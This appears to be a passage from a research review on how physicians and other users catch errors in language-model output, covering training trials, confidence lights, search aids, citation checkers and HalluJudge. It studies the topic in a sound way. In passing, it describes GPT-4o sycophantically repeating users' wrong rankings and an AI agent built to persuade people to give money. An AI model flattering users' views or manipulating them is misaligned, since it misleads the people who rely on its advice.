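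The preprint's 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The averages also understate the effect of faulty recommendations, because half of the second group's cases had no error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, physicians with faulty advice chose the correct diagnosis about 62% of the time, compared with 90.5% for physicians with sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably even larger.

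Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it made physicians less vulnerable to the model's errors. It does show that they can still be vulnerable after 20 hours of training. Without the course, the same errors might have lowered physicians' scores by 25 points, which would mean the training helped a great deal, or by the same 14 points, which would mean it had no effect. The drop might also have been only 8 points, if the course made physicians more willing to rely on ChatGPT.

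Adding two untrained groups of 22 would only partly have shown how training affected the loss. The 14-point loss has a margin of error of almost 6 points. If the loss among untrained physicians had a similar margin, the difference between the two losses would have a margin of about 8 points. A trial of that size would probably detect a drop in the loss from 25 points to 14, but it could easily miss a rise from 8 to 14.

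### Harmful advice or missing help

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information impairs reasoning whatever its source. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may be misled as often as one who reads it in a recommendation from ChatGPT. If so, the result isn't specific to automation, and a course about language models may be the wrong remedy.

To test whether the source of the advice matters, researchers could give some physicians the same faulty recommendations, word for word, but attribute them to a human colleague. If physicians did worse when they thought the advice came from ChatGPT, that would be evidence of automation bias. If they did equally badly with both, the source wouldn't matter. A hospital should worry about the errors in either case, particularly if a model advises on every patient and a colleague on only a few.

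A group that received no recommendations would be at least as useful. The comparison group had sound advice on all six cases, so the other group could have scored lower for two reasons. Faulty advice may have led physicians away from diagnoses they would have reached unaided, or they may have lacked the help that sound advice gave the comparison group. Only the first counts as automation bias under a strict definition, such as the one in the pathology experiment. Akhtar's registry entry for the trial (2025) treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap combines both effects.

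Another trial by the same research group suggests how large the missing help could be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians trained in the use of language models completed up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those who could use a model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

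Suppose physicians lost that benefit in three cases out of six. Their average would fall by half of 27.5, or about 14 points, the same as the drop in the trial with seeded errors. The match is probably partly luck, since the trials had different participants and the benefit of sound advice may have differed too. But losing that benefit could account for the whole drop, so the drop doesn't establish that faulty advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

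### Why trials of access don't measure training

The 27.5-point benefit can't be credited to training either, because everyone in that trial had received it. The researchers varied access to the model instead.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an earlier trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model helped physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine who hadn't taken such a course. They found no significant improvement in the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Perhaps the training in Pakistan taught physicians how to benefit from a language model.

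But Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023, and the one in Pakistan began more than a year later. The trials differed in their models, physicians and medical systems as well as in training. The physicians in Pakistan who worked without a model scored only 42.6%, which left a lot of room for improvement.

Such comparisons are unreliable even between the two trials in Pakistan. Trained physicians with access to an unaltered model averaged 71.4% in one and 84.9% in the other. The 13.5-point gap is about as large as the effect of the seeded errors, and whether the physicians were trained can't explain it.

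The access trial also found that the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could use it. Some of them presumably overlooked or rejected its correct suggestions, or wrote prompts that produced weaker answers than the researchers' prompts did. A course that made these physicians reject more of the model's suggestions could prevent some errors and still lower their average score. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same research group, tested small changes to how the advice is presented to physicians.

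### Learning how models work

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised comparison with a control group to test LLMimic, an interactive tutorial in which the user plays the part of a language model. The 274 US adults in the final sample either completed the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. In the tutorial, users predict the next word of a text, imitate sample answers, and choose between responses according to a reward. They also learn what hallucinations are and see how a model can produce stereotyped or manipulative text.

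Participants then talked with an AI agent that tried to influence them. Depending on the group, it asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels on a booking site.

People who completed the tutorial rated their AI literacy higher, at 55 compared with 51 on a scale that runs to 70. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, which means that if the agent persuaded half of the people who watched the video, it would persuade about 37% of those who did the tutorial. The confidence interval is wide and includes a reduction in odds of only 4%.

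The agent persuaded a smaller share of the tutorial group in all three situations, including the request to support a real charity. That looks more like general resistance than an ability to tell good requests from bad ones, much as the Bad News game made players more inclined to reject both true and false headlines. Fan and colleagues interpret the results more favourably. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 versus $63 on average) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 versus $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused.

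None of the participants had to find a false statement, so the experiment provides little evidence about hallucination detection. A physician who learns from the tutorial that a model generates likely words might become harder to persuade but no better at noticing that "daily" should be "weekly".

### When prompting advice seemed to backfire

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) experiment with the fictitious clothing company also tested a form of training. Of its 758 consultants, 373 worked on that case, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Some worked without a model, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus an overview of its limitations and how to prompt it.

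BCG reports that consultants given both GPT-4 and the overview did considerably worse on average than those given GPT-4 alone. Westenberg gives success rates of 60% to 71% for consultants with GPT-4, and the 60% apparently belongs to those who received the overview.

The difference between 60% and 71% may be due to chance. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly 124 people, and a gap that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the overview had no effect.

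If the overview did cause harm, it may have made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, as BCG suggests. They may also have used GPT-4 for more of the task, or written better prompts that produced more polished arguments for the same wrong conclusion. Prompting advice could help when a model is capable of a task and do harm when it isn't, because in both cases it encourages people to use the model's answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare how much of GPT-4's output each group kept and how often each group checked it against the company's data.

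The overview did mention limitations. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, even participants who were warned about wrong answers didn't challenge the output. That can't be true of everyone who had GPT-4, since 72 consultants challenged it in what appears to be the same experiment. But even a consultant who has been warned must notice that the interviews and the financial data point to different brands to recognize that the model is wrong about this company, and the overview wasn't about the clothing business.

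### Learning to prompt without leading the model

People often include their own view when they ask a model a question, and the model may repeat it back to them. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether prompting lessons could prevent this among 60 people with limited experience of chatbots.

Participants ranked items by their importance for survival in imagined emergencies. They made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o, and then submitted a revised one. Each person completed two of these tasks before the training and two after. The researchers scored the rankings by how closely they matched experts' rankings, which GPT-4o didn't have.

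All participants watched a video that introduced AI literacy and sycophancy. A second video taught 28 of them to write clear, well-structured prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for the AI agreeing with their views, leave their assumptions out of the prompt, and ask for criticism and supporting evidence.

The specialised lesson made no significant difference to participants' final accuracy. Compared with general prompting advice, it also didn't reduce the number of their wrong choices that GPT-4o repeated. It did evidently make GPT-4o copy users' rankings less exactly. The odds that GPT-4o would give a wrong item the same rank as the user had fell by 74% relative to the group given general advice (confidence interval 27% to 91%).

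Even this improvement may be partly an artefact. On a related measure, agreement between users and GPT-4o started out higher in the group given the specialised lesson, so some of its later fall may have been a return to a more typical level. Everyone also learned about sycophancy in the first video, so the experiment can't show how either kind of training compares with none.

The researchers found that users with worse initial rankings received worse advice from GPT-4o, and that the advice was worse when it repeated more of their errors. But a repeated error isn't always copied from the user. People and models may both overvalue the same item because it seems useful, so GPT-4o might have recommended it even if the user had never mentioned it. Asking GPT-4o for a ranking without any user input would show how many of these errors it makes on its own.

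It still makes sense for specialists who want a second opinion to leave out their own answer, and doing so takes no extra effort. A physician who asks, "How often do patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate?" gives the model less to agree with than one who asks it to confirm that the drug is taken daily. But this helps only when the physician already has a question about the dosing interval.

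### Teaching people where a model fails

A user who knows which tasks a model does badly could check those more carefully, or do them without the model. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) built a system to teach users where a model fails. It grouped cases the model often got wrong and used a language model to describe what each group had in common. Lessons based on these descriptions helped people classify images with an image-recognition model, but didn't improve the accuracy of people answering questions with GPT-3.5.

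In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why teaching people a model's error patterns had fallen short. There might have been no patterns to teach, the system might have described them badly, or the researchers might have measured the wrong outcome.

A pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and the model fails often when the pattern applies. Stringham and colleagues measured these as follows:

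coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it

An area counted as weak if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means that at least one answer in three was wrong. By this standard, the errors did form patterns. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five weak areas that covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors.

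Even someone who learned GPT-4o's one weak area perfectly from the lessons, and never used the model for it, would face 88.8% of its errors. The researchers could have found more patterns by lowering the threshold, but users would then have had more to remember and would have avoided the model more often when it was right.

Stringham and colleagues compared methods for describing a model's weak areas, using another model to score how well the descriptions matched the known weak areas, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). The method from the earlier experiment scored 3.25 at best, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. The people in that experiment may therefore have learned vague or misleading lessons. A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored close to 4 in several tests.

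The outcome measure may also have hidden some benefit. A user who recognises that the model is likely to fail on a statistics question doesn't become more accurate if they can't answer it themselves. So the researchers tested whether people could predict the model's failures.

The study's 20 participants were mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. For each of 20 questions, they said whether they would use the model, would not use it, or were unsure. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, taken from an earlier experiment, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants improved, and the average gain was statistically significant, but the results varied widely by subject.

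| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit the question. With 20 questions spread over about 15 subjects, each subject's result may depend on just one or two questions.

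No group judged the questions twice without the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from having more time to think about them. Predictions also improved from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the taught weaknesses. Participants may have concluded that the model could handle anything missing from its list of weaknesses, or they may have become more willing to use the model in general.

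Participants decided whether to use the model based on the question alone, as someone does when assigning work, and never had to find an error in an answer. An analyst who knows that a model is bad at currency conversions could choose which figures to check, but would still have to spot the wrong ones. This knowledge also needs updating, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had different weak areas on the same problems.

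### Practice with a system that fails

The classic test of practice with failures predates today's language models. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do, and participants could look up readings to check its diagnoses. Some participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training.

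Those participants later checked more of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, but the training didn't clearly reduce how often they followed a wrong one.

The small sample could be one reason. Suppose training raises the share of diagnoses that people verify from 50% to 80%, and a person who verifies a wrong diagnosis recognises the error 40% of the time. Training would then raise the share of wrong diagnoses caught from 20% to 32%. In groups of 12, with one wrong diagnosis per person, about four trained people would catch the error, compared with about two untrained people, a difference too small for any statistical test to distinguish from chance.

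People can also check and still let an error through, like the junior doctor who sees the mismatch in the methotrexate letter and signs anyway, or the reader who overlooks the one word that differs. Experiencing failures gives people a reason to check, but these two already do. They need practice at comparing and at acting on what they find, with someone to point out what they missed.

Feedback could provide this, though in the visual search experiments it came with more false alarms. Some medical teachers are trying a more hands-on format. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. Teachers could include known errors in an exercise like this and reveal them afterwards, but they would need to test students on new errors to see whether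 the practice helped.

### How to test whether training works

A convincing trial would randomly assign specialists to receive practice with feedback, a general course of the same length, or no training. The untrained group is needed to measure what training changes. Comparing the other two groups would show whether practice helps more than just spending several hours thinking about AI errors.

Everyone would then review correct and incorrect outputs from their own field, without knowing how many were wrong, and the researchers would calculate d′ and c. Suppose untrained reviewers flag 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct statements, and both forms of training raise the hit rate to 80%. If the false alarm rate rises to 25% after the general course, d′ stays at about 1.5, which means reviewers have only become more suspicious. If the false alarm rate stays at 10% after practice, d′ rises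 to about 2.1, which means they have become better at telling errors from correct statements. Both groups would get the same score on a test containing only faulty outputs.

The share of errors is harder to choose. At a realistic 2%, a reviewer would have to read 1,000 statements to encounter 20 errors, but a test in which half the statements are wrong would make reviewers far more suspicious than they are at work. Researchers could compromise by using long drafts that each contain many correct statements and at most one error. They could also give part of each group a test with more errors, to see whether the benefit of training depends on how common errors are.

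The test should include kinds of error that were absent from the practice material. Physicians who have practised on wrong doses may get better at finding them and still overlook an invented allergy. The course could still be worth paying for if wrong doses are the main danger, but the hospital would need to know that the improvement was limited to them. If participants are told to look for errors, the test may miss a course's most useful effect, which is to make them look without being told. Some participants should therefore receive the drafts as ordinary work to edit and send.

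Finally, the researchers should retest participants after three to six months, because right after a course its examples are fresh and participants know what the trainers care about. The later test needs new outputs of the same difficulty, so the researchers could prepare one large set in advance and randomly divide it between the two dates. They could also add a separate set of errors from a newer model to see whether the skill carries over.

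Such a trial needs more people than most studies so far have had. If individual d′ scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, which is a guess, researchers would need about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.5. Three groups would require about 120 specialists, plus extra to allow for those who don't return for the later test.

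## Checklists, warnings and tools that support checking

People may forget most of an AI-literacy course before they meet the kind of error it covered, whereas a checklist, warning or set of search results can be shown beside the draft as they read. Such an aid can help readers tell wrong statements from correct ones only if it indicates which statements are wrong or prompts a comparison that readers would otherwise skip. An "AI can make mistakes" banner applies equally to every statement, so it should mainly make readers more suspicious of all of them.

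Even a general warning may do more than that, because some readers know the relevant fact but aren't comparing it with the text. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which warnings helped people tell hallucinations from genuine answers. A warning can't help a reader who doesn't know the fact and doesn't look it up.

### An inventory of error types

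A more specific prompt describes the errors readers should look for. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) tested such a prompt with ten scientists and engineers from NASA's Langley Research Center, who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each expert chose three of their own papers and asked 12 questions about them. A system built on Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model, searched the papers and wrote the answers.

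The experts first read the answers, describing their reactions aloud and pointing out anything that seemed wrong. They then worked through an inventory of 34 questions about particular types of error, which the researchers wrote after analysing 68 earlier answers.

Without the inventory, all ten experts noticed places where the model had misinterpreted their papers. When one asked what a diffractive optic is, the model listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction. But only one to three experts mentioned each specific kind of hallucination, such as invented numbers, terms or references. One expert set out to check the citations, and another found a faulty one because it got the expert's own name wrong.

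With the inventory, five experts identified false citation information, according to the paper's text. Its table of results counts eight.

These experts knew the papers better than anyone, yet they overlooked errors that a librarian could have caught. A wrong page number looks like any other page number, so their expertise gave them no reason to doubt it. The inventory helps users notice something worth checking, which is the first step of detection. It could also raise sensitivity, since it names the comparison to make.

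The experiment can't establish that the inventory helped experts tell false citations from real ones, because the researchers didn't count false alarms. An expert who became suspicious of every citation would also have found the false ones. In addition, every expert used the inventory on answers they had already read, and no group reread the answers without it. But a second reading alone probably doesn't explain the result, since five experts noticed self-contradictions on the first reading and no more did on the second.

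The inventory helped experts find some kinds of error, but not more invented numbers or terms. On the first reading, only one expert had noticed an invented number and only one an invented term. The answers may have contained few such errors, or experts may need more than a prompt to find them. All these counts are rough because there were only ten participants. If five of ten experts find false citations, the true rate among similar experts could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

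The experts also found the inventory tiring. Asking all 34 questions about each of 12 answers would take 408 judgements. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest having software check citations, page numbers and notation, so that experts can focus on questions such as whether an answer missed a paper's main point.

### A coloured signal for each recommendation

A checklist prompts the same questions about every answer, whereas a warning signal can vary with the answer. Qazi and colleagues tested a signal of this kind in a randomised trial posted in June 2026. They had 72 physicians with AI training diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each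 recommendation.

Qazi and colleagues explain the colours in the trial's registry entry. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests
- orange if it was at least that high but below 100%
- green if it was 100%

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 55% average 75% and produce a red light. But ratings of 100%, 100% and 40% average 80% and produce an orange light, even though one model rates the advice as more likely wrong than right. The average can hide one rating far below the others, which might be the most useful thing a physician could learn from the three.

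The general accuracy figure is the same for every recommendation, so it should mostly affect how suspicious physicians are overall. The light can raise sensitivity if its colour correlates with whether the advice is wrong. Both might help physicians notice a problem, but neither supplies the correct diagnosis. The trial tested them together, so it can't separate their effects.

Physicians with the two aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers more than error detection. According to a copy of the registry entry published by Syfrah (2026), the most accurate final diagnosis is worth 18 points and a reasonable alternative is worth 9. Each plausible diagnosis, correct finding or correct next step is worth at most 1.

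The 7.6 points are also an average over three cases with sound advice and three with faulty advice, so very different results on the two kinds of case could produce the same figure.

| Effect on cases with sound advice | Effect on cases with faulty advice | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| −5 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

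In the last row, the aids make physicians doubt sound advice as well as faulty advice. That is worthwhile when half the advice is faulty, but it does more harm than good when faulty advice is rare. A hospital would therefore need separate results for sound and faulty advice before adopting the lights.

### When a wrong answer gets a green light

Marking a wrong recommendation as reliable, for example with a green light, could leave the physician worse off than not marking it. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up correct answers far more often when the system's citations seemed to support its wrong answers.

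Suppose physicians catch 50% of faulty recommendations when there is no light, 80% when the light is red or orange, and 20% when it is green. If 30 of 50 faulty recommendations get a red or orange light, physicians catch 24 of those and 4 of the 20 with a green light. The total of 28 is slightly better than the 25 they would catch without lights. If only 20 get a red or orange light, the total falls to 22. With these invented rates, the lights help only if they flag more than half the errors.

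Errors were probably easier to flag in the trial than they would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it might never have given. In ordinary use it would be rating its own advice, and a gap in its knowledge that caused an error could easily keep it from flagging that error.

The strict rule for green reduces this danger, because a single rating of 99% turns the light orange. But if most sound recommendations also get an orange light, physicians may learn to ignore it.

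### Search results beside the answer

Coloured lights can point to a doubtful recommendation, but the physician still has to find the right answer, which search results can supply. Nahar and colleagues showed 560 non-specialist US adults nine general-knowledge questions with answers from language models. Three answers were correct, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves, with a query already typed in.

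Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. At the end, they rated the system on a similar scale for qualities such as reliability and helpfulness.

| | Correct answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Opinion of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| Three results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

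Ratings of correct answers stayed the same or rose when people had search results, and the gap between correct answers and minor hallucinations roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when people were shown results and 0.74 when they ran their own search. This is good evidence that the results helped people tell the two apart, because suspicion alone would have lowered the ratings of correct answers too. Still, people with search results rated minor hallucinations above the middle of the scale, so many of these errors must still have looked fairly accurate.

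People who ran their own search were also more confident in their ratings than the other two groups. Nahar and colleagues suggest that searching gave the searchers a sense of control. But the differences in confidence between groups weren't statistically significant for minor hallucinations.

Search results lowered people's opinion of the system by about 0.2 points. The researchers see a dilemma for developers, because a feature that exposes errors makes the product look worse. But six of the nine answers were wrong, so a lower opinion was justified. In ordinary use, with far fewer errors, the search results would more often confirm the answer, and the drop in opinion might shrink or disappear.

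Specialists may benefit less than these participants did. The search results contained a correct answer about nine times out of ten, which is likely for general knowledge but much less likely for a difficult clinical question. The results also depend on the query. A physician who searches for the first treatment for the fast heart rhythm in the asthma case will find adenosine, the wrong answer the model gave. The warning is likely to appear only if the search mentions asthma, and a physician who thinks to include it has already noticed the problem.

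### Sources compared with explanations

A model can also explain its answer, and the explanation is quicker to read than several web pages. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023) compared model explanations with retrieved passages, using 80 online workers who judged whether claims were true. Workers who read an explanation were faster than those who read the passages and about as accurate, but they tended to accept the explanation when it was wrong.

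The same model produces both the verdict and the explanation, so the explanation usually supports the verdict even when the verdict is wrong. A retrieved passage exists independently of the verdict and can contradict it. This difference is smaller if the system shows only the passages it cited for its answer, as CORA did in the dermatology experiment.

Si and colleagues also had the model argue both for and against a claim. This reduced overreliance but didn't make people significantly more accurate than retrieved passages did. Showing passages with an explanation was no better than showing passages alone. For a specialist checking a dose, the most useful support is probably the relevant line from a drug reference, and an added explanation may take time to read without helping.

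### Answering before seeing the model's answer

All of these aids reach the reader with the model's answer or after it. One alternative is to make people commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 online participants. They also tested making people wait for the system's recommendation or click to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away.

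Answering before reading the model's draft helps with recall, because the reader has to retrieve the relevant fact without seeing the model's version. Writing the answer down also makes a mismatch easier to see. A physician who has written "weekly" for methotrexate is more likely to notice "daily" in the draft.

A fall in overreliance doesn't by itself prove that people have become better at telling the system's correct answers from its wrong ones, since people who ignore a system also accept fewer of its errors. It also remains difficult for people to act on a mismatch between their own answer and the system's. In the dermatology experiment, all the physicians answered before seeing the system's answer, and some still gave up correct answers when the system was wrong.

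Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, which is a practical problem because people who dislike a step will look for ways around it. The benefit was greater among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Nahar and colleagues found a similar but more limited effect, in which such people gave lower accuracy ratings to major hallucinations but not to minor ones.

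If physicians wrote every letter themselves before reading the draft, the draft would save them no time. They could instead start by writing down two or three facts that would do serious harm if wrong, such as the dose, the interval between doses and any allergies. No experiment seems to have tested this shorter version on drafted documents.

### Automatic reference checks

Software can check some facts without the reader's help. A citation checker searches databases for each reference's title or identifier and compares the authors, journal and year with the record it finds. People tend to skip these steps. The checker takes only a few seconds per reference, so it is worth using even when fabrications are rare. It can also raise sensitivity, because the missing or mismatched records it flags are closely associated with fabrication.

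A citation checker can't tell whether a real paper supports the claim attached to it. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, asked two models to draft an update to a German guideline on a rare group of lymphomas. One of them, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, fabricated 12 studies. In another 15 instances it gave the wrong data for a real study, in some cases by attributing one trial's results to another. A citation checker would catch at most the 12 fabricated studies among these 27 errors.

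Someone has to open the paper to catch the remaining errors. In the same draft, 11 of 13 trial results were correct in the first half and 5 of 13 in the second, which suggests that readers should stay attentive towards the end. This is a single document, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

A citation checker also flags some real papers. The model often swapped a paper's first and last authors, which would trigger a mismatch, and gaps in databases have the same effect. A flag should therefore prompt the reader to look for the paper rather than automatically remove the reference.

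### HalluJudge and code review comments

Code review comments can't be looked up in a database, so *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare each AI-written comment with the code change under review. The tool rates the comment from 0 (fully supported by the change) to 4 (completely unsupported). In one example, a comment warns that attackers could tamper with a database query, but the change contains no such query.

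The researchers tested HalluJudge at Atlassian, a company that makes software for development teams. Annotators examined 143 comments from the company's AI reviewer and classed 32 as hallucinated. The best version of HalluJudge had an F1 score of 0.85. F1 combines two rates:

precision = hallucinated comments flagged ÷ all comments flagged

recall = hallucinated comments flagged ÷ all hallucinated comments

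F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The paper also reports 0.85 for precision and recall, but recall can't be 0.85 under this definition, because catching 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88. The published figures may instead average the scores for hallucinated and sound comments, weighted by the number of comments in each group. If so, HalluJudge caught only about two-thirds of the hallucinated comments and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the sound ones. A tool that flagged nothing would have an F1 of 0.68 by the same method.

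The second headline result is that 67% of HalluJudge's assessments agreed with developers' preferences. This figure comes from 557 comments that developers had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It is the average of two percentages, for a version that used a simple prompt:

- Of the comments that HalluJudge passed, 69% had a thumbs-up.
- Of the comments with a thumbs-up, HalluJudge passed 65%.

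But developers had given a thumbs-up to 370 of the 557 comments (66%), so comments picked at random would have done almost as well on the first measure. The two percentages imply that HalluJudge passed about 58% of the comments developers disliked, compared with 65% of those they liked. Used as a filter, it would have hidden about 130 comments that developers found useful.

This is weak evidence for or against HalluJudge, because developers may dislike a correct comment about something trivial, or give a thumbs-up to an invented edge case that sounds sensible.

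HalluJudge is poorly suited to detecting invented edge cases because it checks comments against only the code change. Suppose a change adds the dashboard function mean_latency, which fails on an empty list, but its caller, in an unchanged file, rules out empty lists. The comment about division by zero matches the change, so it passes. HalluJudge might also flag a correct comment as unsupported if the comment depends on another file. A programmer has to trace the path from a public entry point to judge either comment.

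The simple version of HalluJudge costs less than one US cent per comment, so it could still be a cheap way to remove comments unrelated to the code. Atlassian's reviewer writes more than 40,000 comments a month, and checking them all would cost about $360 a month.

### When the second model makes the same mistake

Using one model to check another works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each give the wrong dosing interval in 50 of 1,000 letters, and the software approves a letter whenever they agree. The table compares the case where their mistakes are unrelated with the case where the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes.

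| | Mistakes are unrelated | Half the mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 902.5 | 925 |
| Both models wrong in the same way | 2.5 at most | 25 |
| Approved letters with a wrong interval | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Without the second model, 5% of the letters would have a wrong interval. The check removes almost all of these errors in the first case but only half in the second. In both cases, the physician sees the same message, that two models agree.

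The numbers are invented, but models do share mistakes. All five models in Churilov's test produced some of the same nonexistent package names. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may all have learned the same outdated guideline. Asking one model the same question in several ways is unlikely to solve the problem. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues averaged the ratings from four different prompts, the F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the best prompt alone. One likely reason is that the model misjudged the same comments under different prompts.

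The arrangement of the models also limits what they can find. Knauer and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro list suspected errors in 28 published cancer guidelines, then had o4-mini-high verify and filter the list. The second model could remove false alarms, but its role didn't include searching for errors the first had missed. The method still found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, such as typos, as well as some clinically relevant errors, including an invalid scoring formula. The researchers checked every flag by hand but didn't measure how many errors both models missed.

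A check that doesn't depend on a language model avoids shared mistakes of this kind. For example, a user can consult a drug reference, search a database of published papers, or run a program and compare its output with a result that a person worked out beforehand.

### Matching the check to the error

No single aid covers every kind of error, so the right check depends on the kind of error. When time is short, it makes sense to start with the statements that would do the most harm if wrong. Most of the evidence for the checks below comes from studies of laypeople or very small groups.

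| Possible error | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Run a citation checker, then find the paper behind each flag | Evidence that experts overlook these errors unprompted (Martin-Boyle and colleagues); the benefit of the checker is reasoning |
| Real source misreported | Open the source and compare the exact figure or finding | Evidence that models make these errors (Knauer and colleagues); the check is reasoning |
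| Wrong fact that the reader knows | Write down the answer before reading the draft | Evidence from laypeople (Buçinca and colleagues); its use on drafts is reasoning |
| Wrong fact that the reader doesn't know | Search for the question, including the details of the case, without the model's answer | Evidence from laypeople that search results help (Nahar and colleagues); the wording of the query is reasoning |
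| Omission | Return to the original request and list what a good answer must contain | Reasoning |
| Wrong result from code | Run it on boundary cases, with expected results written beforehand | Reasoning |
| Invented edge case | Trace a path from a public entry point to the reported failure | Reasoning |
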